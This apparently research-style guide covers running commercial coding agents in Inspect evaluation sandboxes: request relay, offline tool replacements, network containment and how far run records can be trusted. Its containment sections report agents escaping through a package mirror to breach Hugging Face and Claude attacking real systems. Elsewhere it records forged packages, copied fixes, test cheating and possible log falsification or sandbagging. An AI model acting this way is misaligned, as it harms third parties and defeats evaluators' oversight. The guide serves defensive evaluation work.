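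In Inspect SWE, the option that sets OpenCode's request format may also affect the instructions the model receives. The option, `opencode_model`, selects the company whose format OpenCode uses, and it defaults to `anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-5` whatever model is under test. Liu and Han found that OpenCode picks its system prompt by matching patterns in the model's name, so a GPT model tested with the default might receive instructions meant for Claude. Meridian Labs, however, describes the option as affecting only the format. Reading the first recorded request would show which system prompt OpenCode sent.

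Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface in all three harnesses to check whether translation had distorted their comparison. On 45 hard tasks, Claude Code passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, and the other two harnesses passed 37 and 38 in one run each. Claude Code therefore had no lead even without translation. The check is indirect, though, because it changed the model along with the interface. A direct check would run one model in Claude Code both with and without translation.

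### A configuration for the most faithful relay

The code below runs Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and preserves as much of the original request as Inspect's bridge allows. Meridian Labs does not list the two forwarding options for its ready-made Claude Code agent, so the code opens the bridge directly. `task_text` is the text of the task.

```python
async with sandbox_agent_bridge(
    state,
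    forward_generation_config=True,
    forward_client_headers={
        # add every value that this Claude Code version sends
        "anthropic-beta": ["context-management-2025-06-27"],
    },
    model_aliases={
        "claude-haiku-5-5": get_model("anthropic/claude-haiku-5-5"),
    },
) as bridge:
    result = await sandbox().exec(
        cmd=["claude", "-p", task_text,
             "--model", "claude-sonnet-5-5",
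             "--dangerously-skip-permissions"],
        env={
            "ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL": f"http://localhost:{bridge.port}",
            "ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN": "placeholder",
            "ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_HAIKU_MODEL": "claude-haiku-5-5",
            "CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER": "0",
        },
    )
```

The evaluator should leave the output limit and reasoning effort unset in Inspect, so that Claude Code's own values apply. Context management needs both the header and a matching field in the request, so it is also worth checking in a recorded request that the field got through.

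Under Inspect's defaults, the evaluator's own harness and Claude Code run with the same reasoning effort and output limit. In this configuration Claude Code uses its own values, so a difference in score could come from the effort setting alone. Liu and Han avoided this for Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash by setting the effort to high in all three harnesses. An evaluator who wants the best performance a customer could get should use the product's own setting, and one who wants to isolate the effect of the harness should set the same effort in both.

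By default, any program in the sandbox can call the bridge, so a script written by the agent could ask for longer replies or use the helper model at the evaluator's expense. The agent can reach every model named in `model_aliases`, so UK AISI advises against listing the model that grades the answers.

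## Which tools stop working offline, and what can replace them?

A commercial coding agent in a sealed sandbox may lose some of its tools even if it can still reach its model. An evaluator can partly replace most of them.

| What stops working | Replacement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the agent downloads at first use | A copy placed in the sandbox image in advance | The evaluator has to know about the download |
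| Package installation | A package mirror, which is a local copy of a public software library | Recent packages may contain the answer to the task |
| Web search and page fetching | A frozen document store | The agent finds only what the evaluator saved |
| Remote tool servers | A server cached when the image is built, or a bridged tool | Caching does not help if the server needs an online service |

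### Programs downloaded at first use

OpenCode's `grep` tool finds text inside files, and its `glob` tool finds files by name. Both depend on ripgrep, a search program that OpenCode downloads the first time it needs it. Without a network, the download fails and neither tool works. The agent can still read files and run commands, so the run looks normal from outside.

Liu and Han put ripgrep in the container for their main results, but they also ran OpenCode as shipped. The table shows the effect of leaving ripgrep out, calculated from the gap between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent in each case.

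| Model | Tasks | Change in pass rate without ripgrep (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45 hard tasks | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 hard tasks | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 hard tasks | +4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 447 other tasks | −2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 447 other tasks | +2 |

These numbers do not show that the missing file hurts OpenCode in general. The 11-point drop is five of 45 tasks in single runs, which could be chance, and the runs without ripgrep also used slightly older versions of OpenCode. The model can still search by running Linux's own `grep` command in the shell. Even with ripgrep available, OpenCode's `grep` tool supplied only about 9 percent of the text that GLM-5.3-Flash received from OpenCode's tools.

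With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode tied with Claude Code on the hard tasks when OpenCode had ripgrep, but trailed by 11 points without it. An evaluator who ran only the second comparison might have blamed OpenCode's design for the gap, when the cause was a missing file that any customer's copy would have downloaded in seconds. The versions of Claude Code that Liu and Han used avoided this problem because they have no separate text-search tool when the shell is available.

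Meridian Labs' guide to running OpenCode under Inspect covers installing the agent but does not mention ripgrep, so the evaluator should add it to the image. To find other such downloads, the evaluator can run the agent once with the network on, have it use every tool, and note which servers it contacts.

Software bundled with the agent can also cause failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on a corrected set of 642 programming tasks, using OpenCode and another harness, Pi. Both harnesses include their own copy of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 13 of roughly 3,850 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with that copy, and the grading software crashed because it used a different copy. These attempts counted as failures.

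### Package installation

In tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. Coding agents install libraries that a project is missing, and hacking agents install extra tools. Evaluators can reduce this need by choosing a sandbox image with many packages already installed. UK AISI's examples for Claude Code and Codex CLI use Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools.

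A package proxy or a mirror like Liu and Han's can supply the rest. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project that trains coding agents, lets its sandboxes reach a password-protected proxy and almost nothing else. A proxy usually fetches packages from the live library, so it can deliver their newest releases.

A newer release of a package may contain the answer to a test task. CAISI gave OpenAI's o3 real software bugs to fix and found it using package managers such as pip, Python's package installer, to download the latest version of the broken library and read how its developers had fixed the bug. A local package mirror avoids this if all its packages are older than the fix.

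Dan and colleagues gave their agents no package access, only a connection to the model, and some agents forged packages they could not download. In three tasks, Gemini edited the sandbox's store of Go packages or invented entries in the files that list their checksums. Claude Opus 5 and an open-weight model called Inkling made up a package version. These solutions all passed the tests in the agent's own sandbox but failed in a clean copy. The evaluator should therefore grade in a clean copy, and can also state in the task that there is no network. Dan and colleagues added facts like this to five of their tasks.

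The grading software may also need the network. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks because their tests call a public web service. Dan and colleagues kept the network off while the agent worked and turned it back on for grading, because 32 tasks download something then.

### Search that bypasses the sandbox

An offline sandbox blocks `curl` and any page-fetching tool that runs inside it, but not tools that run on the model provider's servers. If the agent has web search turned on, its request to the model lists search among the available tools. The provider's server runs the search, and the model uses the results in its reply. The sandbox's firewall doesn't block this search because only the permitted traffic between the agent and the model passes through it.

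Inspect's bridge therefore withholds provider-side web search, page fetching, code execution and remote tool servers unless the evaluator grants them, for example with `web_search=True`. It also rejects images and documents that the agent gives as web addresses, because a machine outside the sandbox would have to fetch them. The bridge logs a warning when it withholds a tool. Without the warning, the record would look the same as if the model had not tried to search.

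UK AISI notes that most Inspect SWE agents grant web search by default, so an evaluator who uses a ready-made agent in a sandbox with no network may be running an online test without knowing it. Setting `disallowed_tools=["WebSearch"]` for Claude Code or `disallowed_tools=["web_search"]` for Codex CLI prevents this. Meridian Labs lists no such option for OpenCode, so the evaluator should either check the first recorded request for a search tool or open the bridge directly and keep its stricter default.

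An evaluator who uses a network allowlist has to turn search off in the product. Liu and Han did this for Claude Code, and Dan and colleagues did it for Claude Code and Codex.

### A frozen document store

Agents also use the web in ways an evaluator would want to allow. On hacking tasks, CAISI saw them read software documentation and "cheat sheets", and look up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that helps break weak encryption. An evaluator can save manuals and reference pages before the test and let the agent search them with a bridged tool, so the sandbox stays offline.

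The code below does this for Codex CLI, following the pattern in Meridian Labs' guide. The function `lookup` is a placeholder for the evaluator's own search over the saved files.

```python
@tool
def search_documents():
    async def execute(query: str) -> str:
        """Search saved manuals and reference pages.

        Args:
            query: Words to look for.
        """
        return lookup(query)
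    return execute

agent = codex_cli(
    disallowed_tools=["web_search"],
    bridged_tools=[
        BridgedToolsSpec(
            name="library",
            tools=[search_documents()],
            require_proposal=False,  # explained below
        )
    ],
)
```

The store's usefulness depends on how well the evaluator predicts what an agent will look for. It works well for the manual of a known program but badly for a service like FactorDB, where the useful page depends on a number the agent finds during the task. Putting such a site on the allowlist is simpler. Inspect shortens a bridged tool's text results to 16 kilobytes by default, so `lookup` should return the relevant passage rather than a whole manual.

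Evaluators can also allow live search. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes Inspect's own `web_search` tool, and giving every harness the same search tool keeps differences in search quality out of a comparison. If evaluators instead grant provider-side search through the bridge, they can set which sites it may use, and the agent cannot override that choice. But a blocklist has to include every place where the answer appears. For public benchmarks, this means the original project, its copies on other sites and copies of the benchmark itself.

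### Tool servers

Many products can add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to programs that provide tools. Some of these programs, called servers, run on the user's own machine, and others run online.

Even a local server may need the network to start, because it is often launched with `npx`, a command that downloads a JavaScript package if necessary and runs it. Meridian Labs solves this by running the server once while building the image, which leaves a copy in the cache, and adding `--offline` when the agent starts it later. Its example server stores notes for the agent and works offline because everything happens on one machine. A server that queries a company's online database would start normally, but every call would fail. The evaluator could replace it with a bridged tool that returns saved data.

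Losing tool servers probably matters least in a dangerous-capability test, because customers add these servers themselves and a newly installed product has few or none.

### Replacements that fail unnoticed

Inspect runs a bridged tool only if the model proposed that exact call, and only once for each proposal. This rule prevents other programs in the sandbox from using the tool on their own, but it also blocks bridged tool calls from Codex CLI with most current GPT models. With these models, Codex doesn't offer each MCP tool separately. Instead, the model writes a short JavaScript program for a tool named `exec`, and the program calls the other tools. Inspect receives a proposal for `exec` but none for the document search, so it denies every search.

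After each denial, the model receives an error and the run continues. The model may go on without the documents, and someone who reads only the scores would conclude that the documents didn't help. Inspect does not detect this or fail the sample. It only logs advice, once per tool, to set `require_proposal=False`. That setting fixes the problem but lets any program in the sandbox call the tool, which is acceptable for a store of public manuals but much less so for a tool that can change something on the host.

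A lost connection can cause a similar denial. If the agent automatically retries a call after a connection error, Inspect denies the retry because it treats the model's proposal as already used, and the model has to propose the call again.

Inspect SWE has supported bridged tools since December 2025, but there have also been bugs. Meridian Labs fixed one in Codex CLI's calls to MCP tools on 29 April 2026 and another in Gemini CLI's registration of MCP servers on 7 May. Anyone with earlier results that relied on such tools should check that the calls went through. This is quick because Inspect's record marks each bridged call as granted or denied. Before a new test, the evaluator can check that calls work by putting an invented fact in the document store and asking the agent a question that only this fact answers.

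### The case for removing the web

Agents with web access often look up the answer instead of working it out. Liu and Han's audit strongly suggests that this happened in their early DeepSeek and Qwen runs. The agent fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. In 152 of those 312, it cited the number of the task's own bug report or fix, and in 310 it edited a file after the lookup. Among the attempts that Liu and Han could score, 96 percent of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71 percent of those that never used the network. The two groups may have contained different tasks, so copying may not account for the whole 25-point gap. Until the audit, Liu and Han had relied on the prompt alone to keep agents offline.

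Dan and colleagues have better evidence about the size of the effect, because they retested the same tasks. A leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or about two-thirds. The 114 failures somewhat overstate the effect, since a model will fail a few tasks by chance when it repeats ones it has passed.

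*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-game programming, tested five agent configurations with and without network access. With access, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than in their offline runs. Some of the gain may have come from legitimate reading, which this comparison cannot distinguish from copying.

Copied answers can reverse the result of a harness comparison. *Ouroboros* (2026) presents a coding agent that modifies its own harness and compares it with another harness on SWE-bench Pro. Both harnesses reached published solutions through web search or the project's version history. Excluding every task on which either had done so reversed the interpretation of the gap between them. Models also differ in how often they copy answers. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts in Liu and Han's audit, so an open network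 would have helped some models far more than others.

Even without network access, an agent can cheat by finding the fix in the version history that comes with the task. *Arctic-SWE* cites an audit of 731 trajectories that traced 57 percent of the cheating to fixes found on the public web and 9 percent to fixes found in that history. The evaluator has to delete the history separately.

The evidence is weaker for hacking tasks, which matter more here. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems with many published walkthroughs, CAISI found four successes that relied on online solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both 2025 models. It reported that such successes made up at least 0.3 percent of its Cybench records. In UK AISI's later cyber tests, cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier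 AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But these rates also include guessed answers and attacks on the test infrastructure, so the share due to web lookups could be much smaller.

### The case against removing it

If a model fails a hacking task offline, the evaluator can claim only that it failed using its training and the contents of the sandbox. A real attacker using the same product could also give the model manuals, forums and published attack code from the web. CAISI accepts that for some tasks full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's abilities.

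A copied answer may lead a company to add safeguards it does not need, while a missing manual may lead it to release something dangerous. An evaluator supporting a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore worry more about missing manuals, though an evaluator comparing harnesses has good reason to worry about copied answers.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as cheating. Someone breaking into a particular company's network won't find a published walkthrough, as they might for a competition problem, but they would use published code that exploits a known software flaw. CAISI had to draw this line for CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack software with known flaws. Its old rules forbade looking up any further details of the flaw. The new rules let the agent download the software's source code, as human researchers do, but still forbid published analyses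 and attack code. A test under these rules measures whether the model can develop an attack itself, not whether a criminal with the model and a search engine could carry one out.

CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline and lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites. This seems a sensible default, because fixes for public bugs are easy to find online and agents have few legitimate uses for the web in coding tasks. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about what attackers can do could also repeat the failed hacking tasks with the web open. If the model still fails, the result supports a broader claim than any offline test can. If it succeeds, someone has to read the trajectory to check whether it found a walkthrough.

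An open network also lets the agent act on real systems. UK AISI gave models unrestricted internet access to measure their maximum capabilities and recorded 19 unauthorized actions, none of which caused real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

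## Does the sandbox still contain the agent after the port?

After a port, containment depends almost entirely on the evaluator's sandbox, because evaluators usually have to turn off the product's permission prompts and built-in sandbox to run it headless. Inspect SWE turns them off by default. Evaluators have usually also made openings in their own sandbox so that the agent can work, such as a bridge, a package mirror or a list of permitted sites.

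When Inspect runs its own ReAct agent, the loop runs on the host machine and only the model's commands run in the sandbox. In a port, Claude Code or Codex CLI runs in the sandbox too, so a model that takes control of the sandbox also controls the program that runs its commands.

### Hardening the sandbox

UK AISI recommends no network access, or access only to the hosts the task needs, when testing models that may try to bypass controls or manipulate the evaluation, such as a model without safeguards in a hacking test.

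A list of permitted hosts should be short and exact. Docker warns that the default list for its agent sandboxes includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models. Even with an exact list, code may be able to reach other hosts. Anthropic says this can happen in its own sandbox software, because the proxy normally relies on the host name a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations, can send permitted traffic through a stricter proxy outside the sandbox. By default, this proxy accepts little more than requests to read a page or file, but METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* cautions that the web address in such a request can carry data out.

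The sandbox should contain no credentials, although the allowlist design requires the model key to be there. For other services, Hawk's proxy adds the secret to permitted requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent never holds it.

UK AISI also advises against writable host folders, because an agent could use them to change files that programs outside the sandbox later read or run. Inspect's optional server for intervening in a live run has no password, and some Docker setups let a container connect to ports on the host that are meant to be private. The evaluator should therefore keep the server on its default setting, which does not use a network port.

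An ordinary Docker container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. UK AISI therefore suggests gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the host, or a virtual machine, which protects the host even better. The table is based on METR's *Isolation Levels*, which describes these options as Hawk provides them.

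| Sandbox | Kernel that the agent's programs use | Limits in Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own | No protection if the agent exploits a kernel flaw |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program on the host | No GPUs |
| Small virtual machine (Nitro or Kata) | A separate one inside the virtual machine | No GPUs; 32-bit programs fail by default |

Stronger isolation can make a task harder. In a Nitro sandbox, a debugger can attach only to a program it started. Hacking tasks can involve debuggers and old 32-bit programs, so a model might fail them in Nitro for reasons unrelated to its skill. On Kata's two stricter networks, the system must record each program's start before the program can run. In one METR measurement, a loop started about 35 programs a second on the strictest network and about 410 on the open one. An agent that runs many short commands could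 run out of time because of this delay, so a comparison between harnesses should use the same kind of sandbox for both.

Running the agent under an ordinary user account is a weak safeguard, because a capable model may become root inside its container. It could then interfere with the bridge, including the replies that reach the agent. Hawk's `strict` level is designed for an agent that may be root, and it removes most of root's usual powers.

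### What the bridge exposes

Any program in the sandbox can call the bridge because Inspect normally can't tell whether a request came from Claude Code or from a script the model wrote. Such a script could run its own agent loop without Claude Code's prompt or limits, although Inspect would still record its model calls.

The script still has no access to the real key and can't freely choose models. A web page open in a browser inside the sandbox can't use the bridge, because the proxy rejects the kinds of request a page can send. The larger risk comes from what the evaluator adds. A bridged tool runs on the host, so it is a possible route out even when the sandbox has no network, and provider-side search is another.

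Some frameworks, such as Inspect Swarm, run each agent under its own user account and can restrict the bridge to that account. This blocks other accounts, except root, which can act as any user. It doesn't block the agent's own scripts, because they run under the same account.

Inspect's tool approval can replace some of the product's permission prompts. A person or a program reviews each tool call before the agent receives it, and if the reviewer rejects the call, the model has to propose something else. The reviewer sees the command but not everything it does once it runs, so a harmless-looking command that starts a long script could be approved. A human reviewer would also struggle to keep up with hundreds of calls per run, so human review suits a few high-risk runs better than a large benchmark.

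### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit security flaws. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared package mirror that OpenAI provided so agents could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

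The mirror also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Many sandboxes used the same copy of it with the same credentials, and its software was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the mirror to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

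Faulty tasks gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to complete them. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join in when they had more room to reason. Evaluators give models long reasoning budgets to improve elicitation, so the settings that best support a claim that a model lacks a capability may also make the model hardest to contain.

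OpenAI says the agents were looking for published solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could exploit it. If METR is right, keeping the solutions private would not have removed the agents' main reason to look.

The attack followed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the mirror. It shut the mirror down but resumed cyber tests two days later with some fixes in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed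 it.

OpenAI does not name the harness. It says it evaluates research models with "lightweight, generic system prompts" and ran these tests without its production safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the production Codex harness and prompt could cut the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task to less than one percent of the original rate. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI calls the Codex harness the ChatGPT harness.

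The result suggests that a port could be safer than a plain harness if it keeps the product's prompt, but it would still need a good sandbox. One percent of 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent can be enough to cause a breach. OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the rest of the harness.

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym, removed the package mirror from the research environment and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It also initially cut off all outbound traffic. Its longer-term plan has two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another around the wider group of machines. High-risk tests may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cache of web content that some of them need.

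OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims in hindsight that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but METR's investigation did not cover the planned fixes.

### Anthropic's open test environments

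Anthropic's failure was simpler. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations.

Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The prompt didn't limit where Claude could look for the secret it had to find, so Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

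The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Three incidents can't establish a trend, but they show that an evaluator can't count on the model to notice that the sandbox is open.

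Anthropic does not name the harness used in these runs either. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised continuous monitoring of evaluation records, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside suppliers. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also temporarily halted AI training.

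Reading a sample of records would probably have missed the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one of the six. A test connection from inside the sandbox could have revealed the open network before the first run.

### Checks before a run

METR notes that Hawk does not yet have an automatic test for sandbox escapes. METR advises evaluators to read back the final network settings before a sensitive run and confirm they allow only the intended hosts. At the `strict` level, Hawk will not start if one of its protections is unavailable, so evaluators can use a small trial run to confirm that they are in place.

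The evaluator should also test the network from inside the sandbox. The script below runs in place of the agent, with the bridge open and all other settings the same as in the real test. It assumes that the sandbox has no permitted hosts.

```bash
curl --version > /dev/null || exit 1    # without curl, the test proves nothing

must_fail() {
  if curl -k -s --max-time 10 "$1" > /dev/null; then
    echo "OPEN: $1"
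    exit 1
  fi
}

must_fail https://example.com           # a public site, by name
must_fail http://1.1.1.1                # a public site, by number
must_fail http://169.254.169.254        # the cloud provider's metadata service

# the bridge must answer, even if only with an error page
curl -s --max-time 10 http://localhost:13131/ > /dev/null || exit 1
```

The numeric address matters because a sandbox may block name lookups but still let traffic through. A cloud machine gets its settings, and often credentials, from the metadata service. The last line guards against a test that passes only because nothing in the sandbox can connect to anything. In Harbor, the script has to run during the agent's phase, when the agent's allowlist applies.

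A script like this would not have exposed OpenAI's weakness, because direct connections were already blocked and the mirror was reachable by design. To find such a weakness, the evaluator has to list every service the sandbox can reach, including bridged tools, and find out what each service can reach. If one of them has internet access, the sandbox is only as secure as that service. Liu and Han's package mirror on the host machine was this kind of service, though ordinary bug fixes give an agent much less reason to attack it than hacking tasks do. If the test needs a mirror, each sandbox should have its own copy with no internet access.

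The tasks need checking too. The evaluator can remove any that nobody has shown to be solvable and make sure that no fictional company shares a name with a real one. The prompt should state which systems are in scope and tell the agent to stop if it reaches anything else. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When comparing two harnesses, the evaluator needs to use the same statement in both.

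Finally, someone has to watch the network logs during the run and have the authority to end it. In Hawk, `hawk stop` ends a run in an orderly way and `hawk delete` removes it immediately. The person on duty should know beforehand which alerts require `hawk delete`.

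## How is the run recorded, and how far can the record be trusted?

After a run, the evaluator has to work out what the agent did and why it stopped. A ported agent leaves three records: the model calls that passed through the bridge, the agent's own log, and the final state of the sandbox.

One record alone can mislead. Liu and Han found 34 OpenCode runs that had ended at the output limit, and in 32 of them the project's files were unchanged. The trajectories show that the last reply in these runs stopped in the middle of the model's reasoning, after a median of only 11 steps. Someone who looked only at the files might conclude that the model did not know where to begin.

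| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge log | Every request to the model and every reply, including the system prompt and tool definitions | Anything in the sandbox that the agent did not put in a request |
| Agent's log | Messages, tool calls, tool results, retries and totals | In Claude Code and OpenCode, the system prompt |
| Sandbox at the end | The files and programs the agent left behind | The order of events, and anything the agent deleted |

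The agent sends a tool result to the bridge only with its next request, so if a time limit stops the run during a command, the bridge log ends with the command and no result.

Inspect also logs a "tool event" whenever it runs a tool itself. UK AISI notes that these events include calls to bridged tools but not to the agent's own tools. A script that counted them would find every shell command in a ReAct run but none in a Claude Code run. Counting the tool calls in the model's replies works for both.

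### Claude Code's own logs

With `--output-format stream-json --verbose`, Claude Code prints one JSON object per line. The first object normally lists the model, the tools, the MCP servers and the plugins, so the evaluator can check that web search is off. The messages, tool calls and tool results follow, with an `api_retry` event for each repeated model request. The last object gives the number of turns, the duration and the estimated cost.

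Claude Code also saves each conversation in a session file and, according to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, only adds to the end of it. But the file is inside the sandbox, where a model with a shell may be able to edit it. Deleting the sandbox also deletes the file, so the evaluator should copy it out first. Since March 2026, Meridian Labs' Inspect SWE can also store Claude Code's printed output, but only in debug mode.

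### A common format

Every product has its own log format, so a comparison usually needs a converter. Harbor converts the logs of Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and several other agents into the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), which Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes. An ATIF file names the agent, its version and its model, and then lists numbered steps. One step might look like this:

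```json
{
  "step_id": 7,
  "source": "agent",
  "message": "I'll check which version is running.",
  "tool_calls": [{
    "tool_call_id": "call_7",
    "function_name": "Bash",
    "arguments": {"command": "cat /srv/VERSION"}
  }],
  "observation": {"results": [
    {"source_call_id": "call_7", "content": "2.4.1"}
  ]},
  "metrics": {"prompt_tokens": 21400, "completion_tokens": 95}
}
```

For installed agents such as OpenHands, Harbor builds this file after the run from the agent's logs, so it can't contain anything the logs left out. Harbor's validator checks the file's form, such as whether the steps are in order and each result refers to a real tool call, but a file with the wrong token counts would still pass.

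ATIF also lets one agent continue another's conversation. According to Harbor, this conversion may drop system messages, images and agent-specific details, while an agent's native session file loads without loss. Neither kind of file restores the contents of the sandbox.

### The agent's account of its own actions

When Inspect's ReAct agent calls a tool to run a project's tests, Inspect runs the command in the sandbox, logs the output and includes it in the next request to the model. Claude Code runs such commands itself and writes the output into its next request. Inspect receives only that text and cannot check it. UK AISI therefore describes the transcript as the agent's own account of its tool use, and recommends a native agent such as ReAct to anyone who needs a reliable record of tool calls.

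The bridge log remains good evidence of what the model read and wrote, because Inspect itself made the calls to the model. If the log contains "all tests passed", the model received those words, but the tests may not have passed.

An unmodified copy of Claude Code probably reports its results accurately enough for most purposes, but a model that had taken control of the sandbox could falsify them. The bridge log and the agent's log would then contain the same false result, so a match between the logs would be only weak evidence that the result is accurate.

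A native harness can also miss some of what the model does. If the model runs a script, Inspect logs the command and whatever the script prints, but not each action the script takes. A model with root access could also replace the programs that Inspect runs. Network logs kept outside the sandbox help with both harnesses because the agent can't edit them.

Tampering threatens a claim that a model lacks a capability less than it may seem, because a model could deliberately underperform without altering any logs. False results are more likely to make a failure look like a success, and scoring the work in a clean copy should catch most of these. But tampering could hide what the agent did outside its task, which matters for containment.

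### Several conversations in one run

The main agent may start subagents, Claude Code makes background calls, and compaction can require a call to write a summary. All these requests go through the same bridge, so the log mixes several conversations. In Inspect, each request can carry one of four labels:

- `root` for the main agent
- `subagent` for a helper, with an ID that separates it from other helpers where possible
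- `utility` for internal work such as compaction
- `unknown` when nothing has identified the source

Inspect relies on the package that runs the agent, such as Inspect SWE, to set these labels. If the evaluator opens the bridge directly, as in the configuration for the most faithful relay, every request is labelled `unknown` unless the evaluator writes the labelling code. Inspect's function for recognising the main agent, `is_root_agent()`, also accepts `unknown` requests, so a turn counter based on it would include every subagent and background call in that case.

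Inspect saves the model name the agent asked for in a field called `requested_model`. This name can help distinguish background or subagent calls from the main agent's calls, but only if the evaluator has set a separate model for them.

Claude Code records subagents in separate session files. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) says that the record of one long task may therefore be spread over many files. The project's documentation mentions a collection of 60 main files and 2,851 subagent files, an average of nearly 48 per main file. According to Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file*, each subagent file can be linked to its parent conversation through a small companion file, whose `toolUseId` field identifies the call that started the subagent.

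Someone counting subagents in transcripts could mistake a change in the evaluation software for a change in the agent's behavior. Meridian Labs began grouping Claude Code's transcript by agent on 24 February 2026. On 2 March it withdrew the streaming events that the grouping relied on, and two days later it restored the grouping in a new version.

Compaction is easy to miss because some harnesses don't log it. Claude Code logged a compaction in 8 of the 45 runs that Liu and Han examined with GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent write no such entry, so compaction may have occurred even if their logs don't mention it. The evaluator can instead look for a sudden drop in the length of the main agent's requests.

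A converted record may split at each compaction. In an ATIF test file from the Go programming language's code repository, one compaction produces three extra trajectories (a summary, some questions and their answers) and a file that continues the main conversation. Another of the project's test files marks repeated steps with `is_copied_context` and omits their token counts so that they aren't counted twice. ATIF 1.7, which NVIDIA documents, can store subagents' trajectories inside the main file. Readers of a converted file should follow all the links between these files and trajectories before counting anything.

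Step limits depend on the same distinctions. In Liu and Han's runs, any model calls by subagents came on top of the 300-step limit.

### Errors introduced by conversion

Liu and Han investigated why Claude Code sent so much more text per step than the other harnesses. In the converted trajectories, its tools appeared to return about twice as much text as they really did, because the converter had added metadata to every tool result. Claude Code never sent that metadata to the model. *zag-cli 0.16.0*, a third-party description of the event stream, lists a structured copy of each result beside the ordinary one, and the converter probably added that copy.

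In the raw log, Claude Code's average tool result was 1,237 characters, close to mini-SWE-agent's 1,186 and OpenCode's 1,103. The extra text per step came from Claude Code's long preamble and from the model's earlier text, which Claude Code keeps in the conversation. An evaluator who relied on the converted file would have wrongly attributed the extra text to the tools.

Liu and Han also checked their explanation by rebuilding the average request from its parts and comparing it with the model company's token count. Their estimates were 6 percent too high for Claude Code, 13 percent too low for mini-SWE-agent and 6 percent too low for OpenCode. The Claude Code estimate came this close only when they assumed the product resends the model's earlier reasoning. They had to infer this from the totals, whereas a bridge log would have shown the reasoning in the requests.

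Even fields with the same name can hold different things in different harnesses. mini-SWE-agent saves a copy of the model's visible message as "reasoning", so Liu and Han left it out when they compared reasoning length across harnesses.

Some software adds another layer of conversion. A package from tidyverse, a project that makes tools for the R programming language, runs Claude Code through Inspect and turns the transcript into R's own chat objects. It also saves the location of the original Inspect log so that readers can check the transcript against it, which every converter should do.

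### Counting tokens

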